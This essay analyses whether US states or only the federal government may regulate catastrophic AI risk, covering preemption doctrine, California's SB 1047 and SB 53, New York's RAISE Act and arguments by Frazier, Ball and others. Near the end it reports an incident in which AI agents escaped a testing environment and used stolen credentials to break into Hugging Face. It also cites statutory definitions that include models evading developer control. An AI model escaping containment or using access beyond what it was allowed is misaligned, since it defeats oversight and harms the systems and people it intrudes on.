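# Should Catastrophic AI Risk Be Governed Only by the US Federal Government?

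## The dispute and the law it turns on

American lawyers, companies and officials disagree about which level of government may regulate catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose a company in California trains a model that might help someone make a pathogen. California could order the company to test the model and report the results, since the company works there and an outbreak would sicken Californians. Congress could write one rule for the whole country, since the company sells the model in every state and abroad, and defense against a biological attack is a federal job. By December 2026, three states had passed laws on such risks, but Congress had passed no comparable statute.

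Critics of the state laws say they intrude on national security and foreign affairs, while defenders see them as the kind of public-safety laws states have always made. The two sides disagree partly about whether states have the legal power to pass these laws and partly about whether they should. The answers can differ, because a state can have the legal power to pass a law that would be bad policy.

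### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them, which a company can count before anyone knows what a model can do. California's 2025 statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and counts any later training that modifies the model.

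Catastrophic risk means a risk of mass casualties or very large damage from an AI model, and each statute sets its own threshold. SB 53 requires a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, found that New York had borrowed this definition for its own law.

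The biological danger from AI is mostly that it could supply expertise. To turn a pathogen into a weapon, a person has to obtain or synthesize it, grow it, keep it alive and spread it. Much of the relevant science is published, but applying it takes training. A model could supply some of that training by answering follow-up questions and working out why a step failed. SB 53 therefore excludes information that anyone could find in substantially similar form elsewhere.

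In cybersecurity, a capable model can search software for flaws and write code that exploits them, much faster than a human team. The worst cases involve power grids, water systems and hospitals, where a software failure can kill people. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws, which makes the danger hard to separate from the benefit.

The military danger depends more on who holds the model. Armed forces can use general-purpose models to sort intelligence, plan operations and guide weapons. A foreign government that stole a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it responds) would gain those abilities without paying to develop them. State law addresses only part of this danger. SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe how they secure their weights, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity.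 A California State Assembly analysis lists that exemption among the changes legislators made to the bill.

### How the Constitution divides power

The federal government has only the powers the Constitution gives it. Article I, section 8 lets Congress declare war, raise armies, provide for the common defense, and regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. Article II makes the president commander in chief and lets the president make treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Neither article mentions disease or dangerous products, and Congress usually legislates on both under its power over commerce.

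A state needs no such grant. It has a general power, called the police power, to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of its people. The Tenth Amendment confirms that the states keep the powers that the Constitution neither delegates to the federal government nor forbids to them. States use the police power to issue quarantine orders, set building codes and license doctors.

Article I, section 10 of the Constitution prohibits states from making treaties or joining alliances. Without the consent of Congress, no state may keep troops or warships in peacetime, enter an agreement with a foreign power, or engage in war unless it has been invaded or the danger is too imminent to allow delay. The text therefore leaves states some room to protect themselves in an emergency, even by war.

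When valid federal and state laws conflict, federal law prevails under the Supremacy Clause of Article VI. The clause makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land and requires judges in every state to follow them.

### Preemption

Under the Supremacy Clause, federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by saying so in a statute. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from regulating an airline's prices, routes or services, so a state cannot cap air fares.

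Field preemption occurs when federal law occupies a whole subject and leaves no room for state rules, even if no statute expressly bars them. Burbank, California, for example, barred jets from taking off between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. No federal statute expressly prohibited local curfews, but in 1973 the Supreme Court struck down Burbank's because federal regulation of aircraft noise was pervasive.

Conflict preemption is narrower and arises when a party cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs a federal purpose. For example, federal law requires generic drugs to carry the same label as the brand-name product. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that patients could not sue generic makers under state law for failing to print a stronger warning, because the companies could not have changed the label on their own.

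In field and conflict preemption cases, the Court has traditionally assumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' historic police powers unless that purpose is clear. This assumption helps a state that can describe its AI law as a safety measure, but it helps less if a judge thinks the law is really about national defense, where states have no comparable history of regulating.

### Exclusive and concurrent authority

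Preemption requires a federal law that displaces state law, whereas exclusive federal authority bars states from acting even when the federal government has done nothing. For example, California could not sign an AI safety treaty with Japan, even if the United States had no such treaty. Under concurrent authority, both levels of government hold the power, and state law remains valid until federal law displaces it.

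Alexander Hamilton gave the classic test in *Federalist* No. 32 (1788). A federal power excludes the states if the Constitution expressly makes it exclusive, as with legislation for the national capital, or grants it to the Union and forbids it to the states, as with coining money. Otherwise, it excludes them only if a similar state power would be "absolutely and totally contradictory and repugnant" to it. Hamilton's example was naturalization, since a uniform rule cannot exist if each state has its own.

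A federal grant of power therefore does not by itself bar states from acting. The Constitution authorizes Congress to make uniform bankruptcy laws, but the Supreme Court accepted in 1819 that states could pass their own while Congress had not acted, as long as they respected other constitutional limits. States also regulate interstate commerce every day, but courts will strike down a state law that discriminates against out-of-state business even if Congress has been silent. In rare cases, courts have also struck down state laws for intruding on foreign relations when no federal act conflicted with them.

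No clause expressly reserves the safety of AI models to the federal government, and section 10 does not forbid states to regulate the companies that make them. Anyone who claims exclusive federal authority over catastrophic risk therefore has to infer it from the powers over war, diplomacy and foreign commerce, which is the hardest of Hamilton's routes. If that inference succeeds, California's rule for the pathogen model is already void, even if nothing replaces it. Otherwise authority is concurrent, and the rule stands until Congress, or an agency with power from Congress, displaces it.

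### SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), sponsored by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down promptly. The bill would have prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. For a violation that caused death, injury or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general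 could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, and up to 30 percent for a later violation.

The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for an expert in weapons of mass destruction. The board would have helped California decide which models were dangerous enough to regulate, which gave opponents a national security argument against the bill. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies were best placed to manage weapons risks, that states would compete with them for scarce experts, and that the federal government should make related choices about investment rules and export controls. The company accepted state rules on matters such as deepfakes and hiring bias.

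The letter makes an early version of the case for exclusive federal authority, but it argues from policy and cites no constitutional provision that would bar California from acting. It also relied on a federal effort that has since changed, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Other opponents objected for reasons unrelated to state power. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren argued that the science of AI safety was too immature to support the duties the bill imposed, that there was little evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models, and that liability for misuse would discourage companies from releasing models openly. Her point about evidence concerned the models of 2024, which were far weaker than today's.

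Wiener's bill made some allowance for federal authority. It required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, the federal testing body that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It did not apply where it would strictly conflict with a federal contract or to the extent that federal law preempted it. The preemption provision was not legally necessary, because the Supremacy Clause would have had the same effect.

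Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for a different reason. Newsom (2024) objected that a threshold based on cost and computation could miss smaller, specialized models that were just as dangerous, and that the bill did not account for whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. Newsom sided with the bill's supporters on federalism, rejecting the view that California has no role in regulating AI's national-security implications and writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. The veto is therefore poor support for the claim that states must not regulate catastrophic AI risk.

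### From the veto to the new Congress

The main events since then, with the passage of SB 1047 for reference, are these:

- **August 28 and 29, 2024:** The California Assembly and then the Senate pass SB 1047.
- **September 29, 2024:** Newsom vetoes it.
- **July 1, 2025:** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **September 29, 2025:** California enacts SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.
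- **December 11, 2025:** President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers onerous.
- **December 19, 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which amendments of March 2026 bring close to SB 53.
- **March 20, 2026:** The White House publishes a legislative framework that asks Congress to preempt state regulation of AI development.
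- **June 4, 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, with a three-year preemption of state laws.
- **July 6, 2026:** Governor JB Pritzker signs Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which adds annual independent audits.
- **November 3, 2026:** Democrats win control of both chambers of Congress.
- **January 3, 2027:** The terms of the new Congress begin.

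The moratorium was the bluntest federal proposal. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, quotes its original wording, which barred states from enforcing any law regulating AI models or systems for ten years, and argues that so broad a ban, with no accompanying federal rules, strained the Tenth Amendment. That objection may not hold. In 2018 the Supreme Court treated the federal ban on state airline regulation as valid because it gave private companies a federal right to operate free of certain state rules, and a court could read an AI moratorium the same way. The version that reached the Senate floor was also less direct, since it would have made states choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving federal broadband money, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

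The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets up a Justice Department task force to sue states, attaches conditions to federal funds, and directs White House advisers to draft a recommendation for Congress. It does not itself void any state law. The resulting framework describes AI development as inherently interstate but would preserve traditional police powers such as protecting children and consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026). Andy Jung, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom who favors federal oversight, wrote for WLF (2026) that only Congress has the authority to preempt state laws broadly.

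These efforts imply that state AI laws are generally valid until displaced, since Congress would have little to preempt if states had no power over the subject. But this is weak evidence against exclusive federal authority over catastrophic risk. The federal proposals also cover many ordinary uses of AI, and Congress often legislates to settle questions that courts could decide either way.

State laws have effects well beyond state borders. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported an estimate by Illinois lawmakers that the three states with frontier AI laws hold about 20 percent of the national population but about 40 percent of the US AI market. Supporters welcome this reach because it creates a national standard in practice, while opponents say it lets three legislatures make policy for the other forty-seven states.

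The next Congress could replace that arrangement, though probably not over a presidential veto. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, put the Democrats at no fewer than 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if all vote. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto to favor light-touch legislation because the administration opposes heavier rules. New York's law takes effect on January 1, two days before the new members' terms begin.

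## The case for exclusive federal authority

Supporters of exclusive federal authority over catastrophic AI risk make four claims, often without distinguishing them. They say that the Constitution already bars states from regulating this risk, that existing federal statutes already override state laws, that the president can override them, or that Congress should. Someone who makes only the last claim can accept that California's SB 53 binds companies today.

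### Who makes which claim

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, makes the constitutional claim most directly. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), he told a House Judiciary subcommittee that AI's threats to national security and economic stability put frontier models "squarely and exclusively" under national authority. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, make a narrower claim in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They argue that some state AI laws burden interstate commerce so heavily that the Constitution forbids them, but they reject the idea that Congress has sole authority over AI.

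The statutory claim comes mainly from the Trump administration. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains that the Justice Department's task force can argue in court that existing federal regulations preempt state AI laws. According to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*, the December 2025 executive order also directed the Federal Trade Commission to act against state laws that force AI companies to deceive consumers, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal standard for reporting and disclosure. A theory about deception has little bearing on a duty to publish a safety plan. A federal disclosure standard would overlap much more with SB 53, but the FCC would have to show that Congress gave it power over AI developers, and its main statute concerns wire and radio.

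Few advocates say outright that the president alone can displace state AI laws. In a commentary on the order, Frazier wrote that it only directs attention to state laws that already violate the Constitution or other law, and that Congress must act. Opponents still take the possibility seriously. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The text of the Supremacy Clause supports this view because it does not mention presidential orders, but courts have let some presidential agreements with foreign governments displace state law.

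Most advocates ask Congress to act. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified at the same hearing as Frazier and urged members to write a national framework promptly (Thierer 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). The institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy Not the States* combines that request with the constitutional claim. It counts more than 180 state AI laws passed in 2025 and predicts that many state rules will violate constitutional principles. If that prediction were certain, courts could strike down many of those rules, and there would be less need for Congress to act.

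### Frazier's constitutional argument

Frazier starts from the Articles of Confederation, the weak national charter that the Constitution replaced. Under the Articles, states taxed one another's trade, and Congress lacked the means to respond to a crisis. He infers that the founders made the federal government alone responsible for matters that affect the country's economic and political stability, and left local concerns to the states. He counts contagions, wars and economic collapse among the national emergencies the founders had in mind. By his reasoning, if frontier AI could cause any of these, only the federal government should regulate it.

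Frazier's main example is biological weapons, which he argues AI has made easier for bad actors to create and use, while defenses have improved more slowly. He cites researchers from Georgia Tech and Yale who concluded that the technical safeguards rest on unfounded assumptions, and that the country should prepare for synthetic pathogens that escape detection. An engineered outbreak would spread across state lines, and no state could prepare the whole country for one. Frazier concludes that state laws, however well intentioned, must not interfere with national preparation.

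The example is good evidence that the federal government has to act, but it does not show that states must stay out. If California required a developer to report that its model could help someone make a pathogen, every federal defense would remain in place, and federal agencies might hear of the danger sooner. Contagion also fits poorly in an argument for exclusive federal power, because states have issued quarantine orders since the founding. Frazier relies on Alexander Hamilton for evidence of the founders' worries, but Hamilton's own test in *Federalist* No. 32 is whether a state power would flatly contradict the federal one, and a subject can be vital to the nation without meeting that test.

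Frazier also argues that a lack of federal law does not give states permission to act. If it did, he says, each of the fifty states would set the limits of its own power, leading to constant disputes. His case depends on this premise as long as Congress has not legislated on frontier models.

The case for exclusive federal authority has some support in case law. Frazier's *The Obstruction Doctrine*, published by the Cato Institute in July 2026, collects the precedents. In an 1852 case about harbor pilots, the Supreme Court said that only Congress may legislate on subjects that are national by nature or that allow only one uniform system. In 1945, it struck down an Arizona law that limited trains to 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars, even though Congress had declined to regulate train length. Freight trains elsewhere often had more than 125 cars, so railroads would have had to split them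 up before entering Arizona and reassemble them after leaving. Frazier compares the Arizona law to New York's RAISE Act, arguing that in both cases the most restrictive state would end up setting the rule for a national system.

These precedents support Frazier's argument less than he suggests. In 1852 the Court upheld the local rule on pilots. In 1945 it weighed the safety evidence and doubted that shorter trains prevented accidents overall, so Congress's silence did not decide the case. Frazier's paper also quotes a 1981 decision about Iowa's limit on truck length. The lead opinion accepted that, when Congress has set no uniform standards, "some burdens associated with state safety regulations must be tolerated", and Iowa lost because its safety argument was illusory. A court following these cases would consider what a state AI law achieves and what burdens it imposes, and would probably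 not void the law merely because the subject is nationally important.

In a companion article, Frazier (2026) concedes that the obstruction doctrine is new and that no single source endorses it, and calls the paper the start of a research inquiry. Frazier also accepts that striking down a state law may leave no rule at all if Congress cannot or does not act. Having no rule is tolerable for the length of trains, but much harder to accept for undetectable pathogens, the threat with which the argument begins.

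### Pig pens and training runs

A training run is the computation, often lasting months, that produces a model's weights. Developers usually make one frontier model and offer it everywhere, so a state that changes the training run changes the product for everyone. This argument is the most distinctive part of Frazier's case, and he uses it to avoid the precedent set by *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states.

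A farmer can build new pens for only the pigs that will be sold in California. Frazier told the subcommittee that "a pig is a pig", but that a model trained to satisfy one state will differ from a model trained to satisfy another. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, an essay version of the testimony, he calls training two frontier models a billion-dollar undertaking and says no company could afford fifty runs. State control also raises a democratic objection, because users in other states never elected the legislators whose law changed the model. Frazier notes that Virginia had about a fifth of the population at the founding but no more authority over national affairs than Delaware.

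The distinction would help someone challenging a state law, but the pork decision is still a difficult precedent. As Perault and Ramaswamy explain, the Court noted that producers could make all their farms comply, separate the pork meant for California, or leave the California market. An AI company cannot easily offer a separate model in California, but it can follow California's rule everywhere. The Court did not think the cost of compliance was enough by itself to invalidate the law, and it declined to adopt a near-automatic rule against state laws with large effects in other states.

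Perault and Ramaswamy answer that some AI developers have fewer choices than farmers. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and use them in any state, so the company cannot withdraw from a single state. Many AI products are also free, so their developers have no price to raise. They point out that after the pork decision, a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on insulin prices because it controlled sales in other states. A court might apply that reasoning to a state rule about training done elsewhere, but it would have less reason to apply it to a California rule, because most leading developers are based there.

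These cases rest on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits state burdens on interstate commerce even when Congress has not legislated. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, expects the most often discussed state frontier laws to survive a challenge under it. Some conservatives also have doubts. The Daily Signal's *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* points out that the core of the doctrine concerns discrimination against out-of-state businesses, while state AI laws treat companies from every state alike.

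### Does disclosure require a second training run?

Frazier's argument is strongest against rules about how to build a model, but current state laws mostly concern what developers disclose. SB 53 requires developers to publish risk assessments, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Center Forward (2026). A company can do all of this without changing how it trains a model. It can also reuse much of the work from one state to the next, since AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) found that the laws of California, New York and Illinois all center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found similar requirements in foreign rules.

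In the Cato paper, Frazier writes that a developer cannot train models that satisfy both New York's mandates and California's expectations. But the New York duties he lists are to publish safety protocols, submit to a new state office and report certain incidents within 72 hours, none of which specifies how developers must train models. Frazier also accepts in his essay that states may require disclosure "in specific contexts", but he does not explain why catastrophic risk should be excluded.

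Even rules about the models themselves would rarely require a second training run. If state rules differed only in strictness, a developer could train one model to meet the strictest standard. It would need two models if the rules contradicted each other, for example if one state required a model to refuse certain questions about viruses and another required it to answer them. SB 1047, with its rules on shutdown and release, came closer to controlling the model itself than SB 53 does.

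A state's disclosure law affects people outside that state. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that a company could not comply by describing only the risks in one state, so another state's law would require a developer in Seattle to publish information about decisions made in Seattle. A company might also delay a release everywhere to avoid publishing a bad test result. These are real burdens on people who had no vote on the law, though they are far smaller than the cost of a second frontier model.

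### Ball and Rozenshtein's request to Congress

A better argument for federal control of catastrophic risk may be that states lack the information to judge it. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) made this case against an early version of SB 1047 in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*. Dean Ball was then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, and Alan Rozenshtein is a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department. They doubted that California, with a $60 billion budget deficit and state pay scales, could hire the experts it would need. They also questioned whether state legislators without access to classified intelligence could weigh safety rules against the damage of slowing a strategically important industry.

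This argument is more closely tied to national security than Frazier's point about training costs. How much a model adds to the danger of a biological attack may depend on who is attempting one and what they already know, and intelligence agencies are more likely to know that than a California legislative committee. This advantage matters only if federal agencies use their classified information and experts, and it matters most when a government has to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release. It matters less for requiring a company to publish its own safety plan, which a legislature can do without classified intelligence.

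Ball and Rozenshtein consider representativeness the more fundamental problem. California could settle the trade-off between risk and progress for the whole country, though most Americans cannot vote there. They accept that SB 1047 would be a good bet for someone convinced that catastrophe was near and that preventing it was worth the delay, but they think the nation as a whole should make that judgment. They also suggest that Congress may have made it already. A bipartisan Senate group had recommended spending $32 billion on AI research while giving little priority to rules for models, and neither major presidential candidate was campaigning for such rules. But choosing not to regulate is different from stopping states from regulating, so they wanted Congress to stop the states expressly.

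Ball and Rozenshtein proposed barring states from setting rules for models themselves, such as licenses, mandatory safety standards and most liability for what users do. States could still regulate particular uses, such as AI in hiring, and enforce general laws on conduct. Ball and Rozenshtein compared models to electrical outlets, which would be far less useful if each state had its own design. Congress could protect the distribution of open-weight models, give the National Institute of Standards and Technology sole authority over technical standards, or presume that users are responsible for their use of a model unless the evidence shows otherwise. They warned that state rules could create barriers to interstate commerce, but did not argue that the Constitution already forbids such rules.

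Ball has since changed his mind on several points. In the autumn of 2025, after a period in the Trump administration, he published a legislative proposal, *Be It Enacted*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He writes that frontier models can give meaningful help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology, and that the risk justifies modest action. He would require the biggest spenders on AI research to disclose how they test for and reduce such dangers, a duty he based on the California law and does not consider a major burden. He would also leave liability to existing common law, which state courts mostly apply. He still wants preemption, through a three-year bar on new state laws covering disclosure and a few other AI subjects. Ball made this proposal alone, so it is not evidence of Rozenshtein's current view.

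The later version is closer to how Congress usually preempts state law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress sometimes preempts state law to draw on federal expertise in national security, but typically replaces it with a federal rule.

### The White House framework

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development on the grounds that it is inherently interstate and has "key foreign policy and national security implications". It makes this argument in one sentence, and does not identify a state rule that has harmed diplomacy or defense or explain how one might. Supporters could add that American models are sold abroad and that foreign governments bargain with Washington over access to them, so a state rule on development might disrupt a national strategy.

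The administration also asks Congress to stop states from penalizing developers when other people use their models unlawfully. Under such a law, if someone used a model to help make a pathogen, the state where people died might be unable to penalize the developer, even for carelessness.

In exchange, the framework offers little federal regulation of catastrophic risk. It recommends that national security agencies acquire the technical capacity to understand frontier models and that they consult developers in planning for the models' dangers. It opposes creating a new federal body to write AI rules. Senate negotiators have since considered a form of federal control that would protect the public much more. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe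 models, while also overriding state AI laws.

### What companies and investors want

OpenAI's position has changed since its 2024 letter against SB 1047. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, now praises California and New York for passing laws that could lead to a national standard. Lehane (2026), in *AI raises the stakes for national security*, calls this approach "harmonization", under which the federal government would govern the most powerful systems and states would handle consumer protection, civil rights and the use of AI in schools and workplaces. Lehane argues that states acting alone often have to wait until harm has occurred and then hold companies liable, while prevention requires technical expertise and classified systems that only the federal government has.

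That description does not fit the laws he praises, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties before anything goes wrong. His comparison with car safety is more useful. The federal government requires seatbelts and airbags before a car reaches the road, so the comparison supports taking over from the states when a federal safety rule replaces theirs.

Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reported that OpenAI's top strategist calls the state-by-state route "reverse federalism". At the same time, the company's president was helping to fund a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that supports preempting state AI laws. The two efforts are compatible if state laws are only a step toward a federal law that replaces them.

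In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Google stressed that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition" (quoted in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Abiri thinks this kind of reasoning fails even on security grounds, because AI capabilities spread too quickly for a short head start to become a lasting lead. The competitive argument also does little to show which government should regulate, since a burdensome federal rule would slow American companies at least as much as a burdensome state one.

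Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, and its main concern is the cost to small companies. Perault and Ramaswamy want Congress to govern the national AI market and states to police harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination. They argue that a large company can have its lawyers handle safety protocols and audits, while a startup may have no lawyers. This difference is a reason to exempt small developers from a state law, and SB 53 already places some of its duties only on the largest developers.

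### How far the argument reaches

Much of this case would also apply to AI laws unrelated to catastrophe. If states may not regulate anything that affects economic stability, they would have to stop regulating banking and insurance, which they have done for generations. The argument about training runs would also apply to a state rule against biased answers if a company had to retrain its model to comply. Frazier's obstruction doctrine is broader still, since he uses it against county bans on data centers and a New York law that makes fossil fuel companies pay $75 billion for climate damage.

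The administration's campaign is similarly broad. Its litigation task force won its first challenge in April 2026 against Colorado's AI Act, which mainly concerns discrimination by algorithms. According to Jung, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement on the day the Justice Department joined the case, and the court blocked enforcement three days later.

An advocate could accept this wide transfer of power or limit the claim to judgments that depend on secret intelligence or the conduct of foreign governments. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it would let states require a good deal of disclosure.

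Frazier would let states regulate the use of AI but not its development, so that they protect people "where harms actually occur, at the point of use". This works fairly well for hiring software, because a state can punish an employer who discriminates and compensate the applicant. With an engineered pathogen, the point of use is the attack, and a state that had to wait for it could do little except treat the sick and prosecute any surviving attackers.

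## The case for state authority until Congress acts

States rarely wait for a disaster before they regulate. For example, they use the police power to inspect dams and license people who handle explosives. Defenders of SB 53 and the RAISE Act place these state AI laws in the same tradition. They argue that protecting residents from mass harm is the oldest use of the police power, and that the power covers such dangers whatever their cause. On this view, a state law on the subject stands until a valid federal law displaces it.

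Weapons and terrorism matter to national security, but states share responsibility for them with the federal government. After a federal court convicted Terry Nichols for his part in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Oklahoma tried him in its own courts and in 2004 convicted him of 161 murders. States also try to prevent bombings by regulating explosives. The federal explosives statute leaves state explosives laws in force unless the two directly conflict, so a seller may have to satisfy both. By the same reasoning, California may try to prevent a mass poisoning even if the poisoner works for a foreign government and gets help from an AI model. Congress chose to share authority over explosives with the states, and it could choose differently for AI.

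### What state officials argue

California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote to the leaders of Congress on November 21, 2025, after reports that they might use the annual defense bill to limit state AI laws (California Attorney General, 2025). He used the traditional language of the police power, the protection of residents' "health, safety, and welfare", and described SB 53 as a guard against catastrophic harm to the state and its people. He also asked that any federal law be "a floor, not a ceiling". This request goes further than defending state authority until Congress acts, because a floor would let California keep stricter rules indefinitely after Congress had acted. Bonta cited no constitutional rule that would stop Congress from choosing a ceiling.

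State officials can accept that the risk concerns national security and still defend their own role. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate AI because of threats to national security and critical infrastructure, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). Their main example was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They wanted federal oversight of safety testing, but they also wanted states to remain able to oversee the industry.

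Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 53, bases his case for state authority mainly on federal inaction. In a February 2026 speech covered in Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026), he called it absurd for Congress to do nothing about AI while forbidding states to act. Some Republicans agree. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee co-sponsored a compromise version of the 2025 moratorium and then turned against it. The Center for American Progress (2025) quotes her as saying that, until Congress passes preemptive legislation, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". She was thinking of children and creators, but her argument would also apply to pandemics.

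Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, adds in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that competition pushes companies to cut safety testing. Suppose one company spends six months on testing while a rival spends three and launches first. The careful company loses customers, so it cuts its next round of testing to three months, then two. A legal minimum would remove the reward for cutting. Bores points to New York's data-security rules, which the state imposed on financial firms in 2017 and extended to other businesses in 2019 without driving Wall Street away.

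Requiring companies to publish safety plans addresses this race only indirectly, because a company could publish a plan with three months of testing and hope that customers did not mind. The bill Bores was defending, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, went further by barring companies from releasing models that their own tests showed posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

Bores also thinks states can adapt faster. In an interview for TechSpective's *Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race* (2025), he said that New York passed about 774 bills in 2023, while Congress passed 27. These counts don't measure the bills' quality or importance. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a stronger version of the argument. It argues that changing a federal law can take years even when there is general agreement,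 so Congress could lock in a standard that the technology soon outgrows. The group proposes letting a federal agency update the rules, which would also remove much of the states' advantage in speed.

The sponsors of the state laws also want federal law. Wiener won a US House seat in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reported that he supports a strong federal regulator, mandatory testing and audits, and a kill switch, but opposes broad preemption. The sponsors do not treat their own laws as sufficient. Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the Illinois law, have asked AI companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with outside verification. The California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* presents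 this pact as an addition to government action.

### Why Anthropic backed SB 53

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before it became law, even though the company would have to obey it. Anthropic wrote that the federal government was the best place to address frontier AI safety, but that progress in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also shared Bores's worry that competition may give developers stronger incentives to cut back on safety work and disclosure as models grow more powerful. A legal duty would hold all developers to the same standard. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic added that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments.

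Anthropic's support depended on what a bill required. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because he thought its precise testing requirements would be too rigid and soon become outdated, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. SB 53 mostly required things Anthropic already did, such as publishing a safety policy and reports on new models.

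Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to support the law, which would cost it little and might cost more for rivals that are less careful. It also has political ties to the law's sponsor. Newsroom America reported that Wiener's House campaign received more than $3 million from Public First Action, a nonprofit with substantial funding from Anthropic. These interests make the endorsement weaker evidence that SB 53 is good policy, but they do not refute the argument about competition, since that argument implies that a careful company will want its rivals to face the same rules.

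Anthropic argues for state authority on practical grounds and does not claim that states have a lasting right to govern frontier AI. It has proposed a federal transparency law with similar duties, partly to make the rules consistent across the country.

### Entrepreneurial federalism

Federal inaction explains why states might want to legislate, but not whether they have anything useful to contribute to national security. In *Federalism and the New National Security* (2025), law professors Ashley Deeks and Kristen Eichensehr argue that they often do. They discuss state measures against China and Russia, such as limits on Chinese drones and on business with Russian companies, but do not extend their theory to frontier AI.

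"Entrepreneurial federalism" means state action, outside any federal program, in an area that the federal government has traditionally dominated. The state creates a role for itself under its own legal powers, rather than carrying out a federal scheme such as the Clean Air Act, as states do under cooperative federalism. Calling a state law entrepreneurial does not imply that it will succeed or that it is legally valid.

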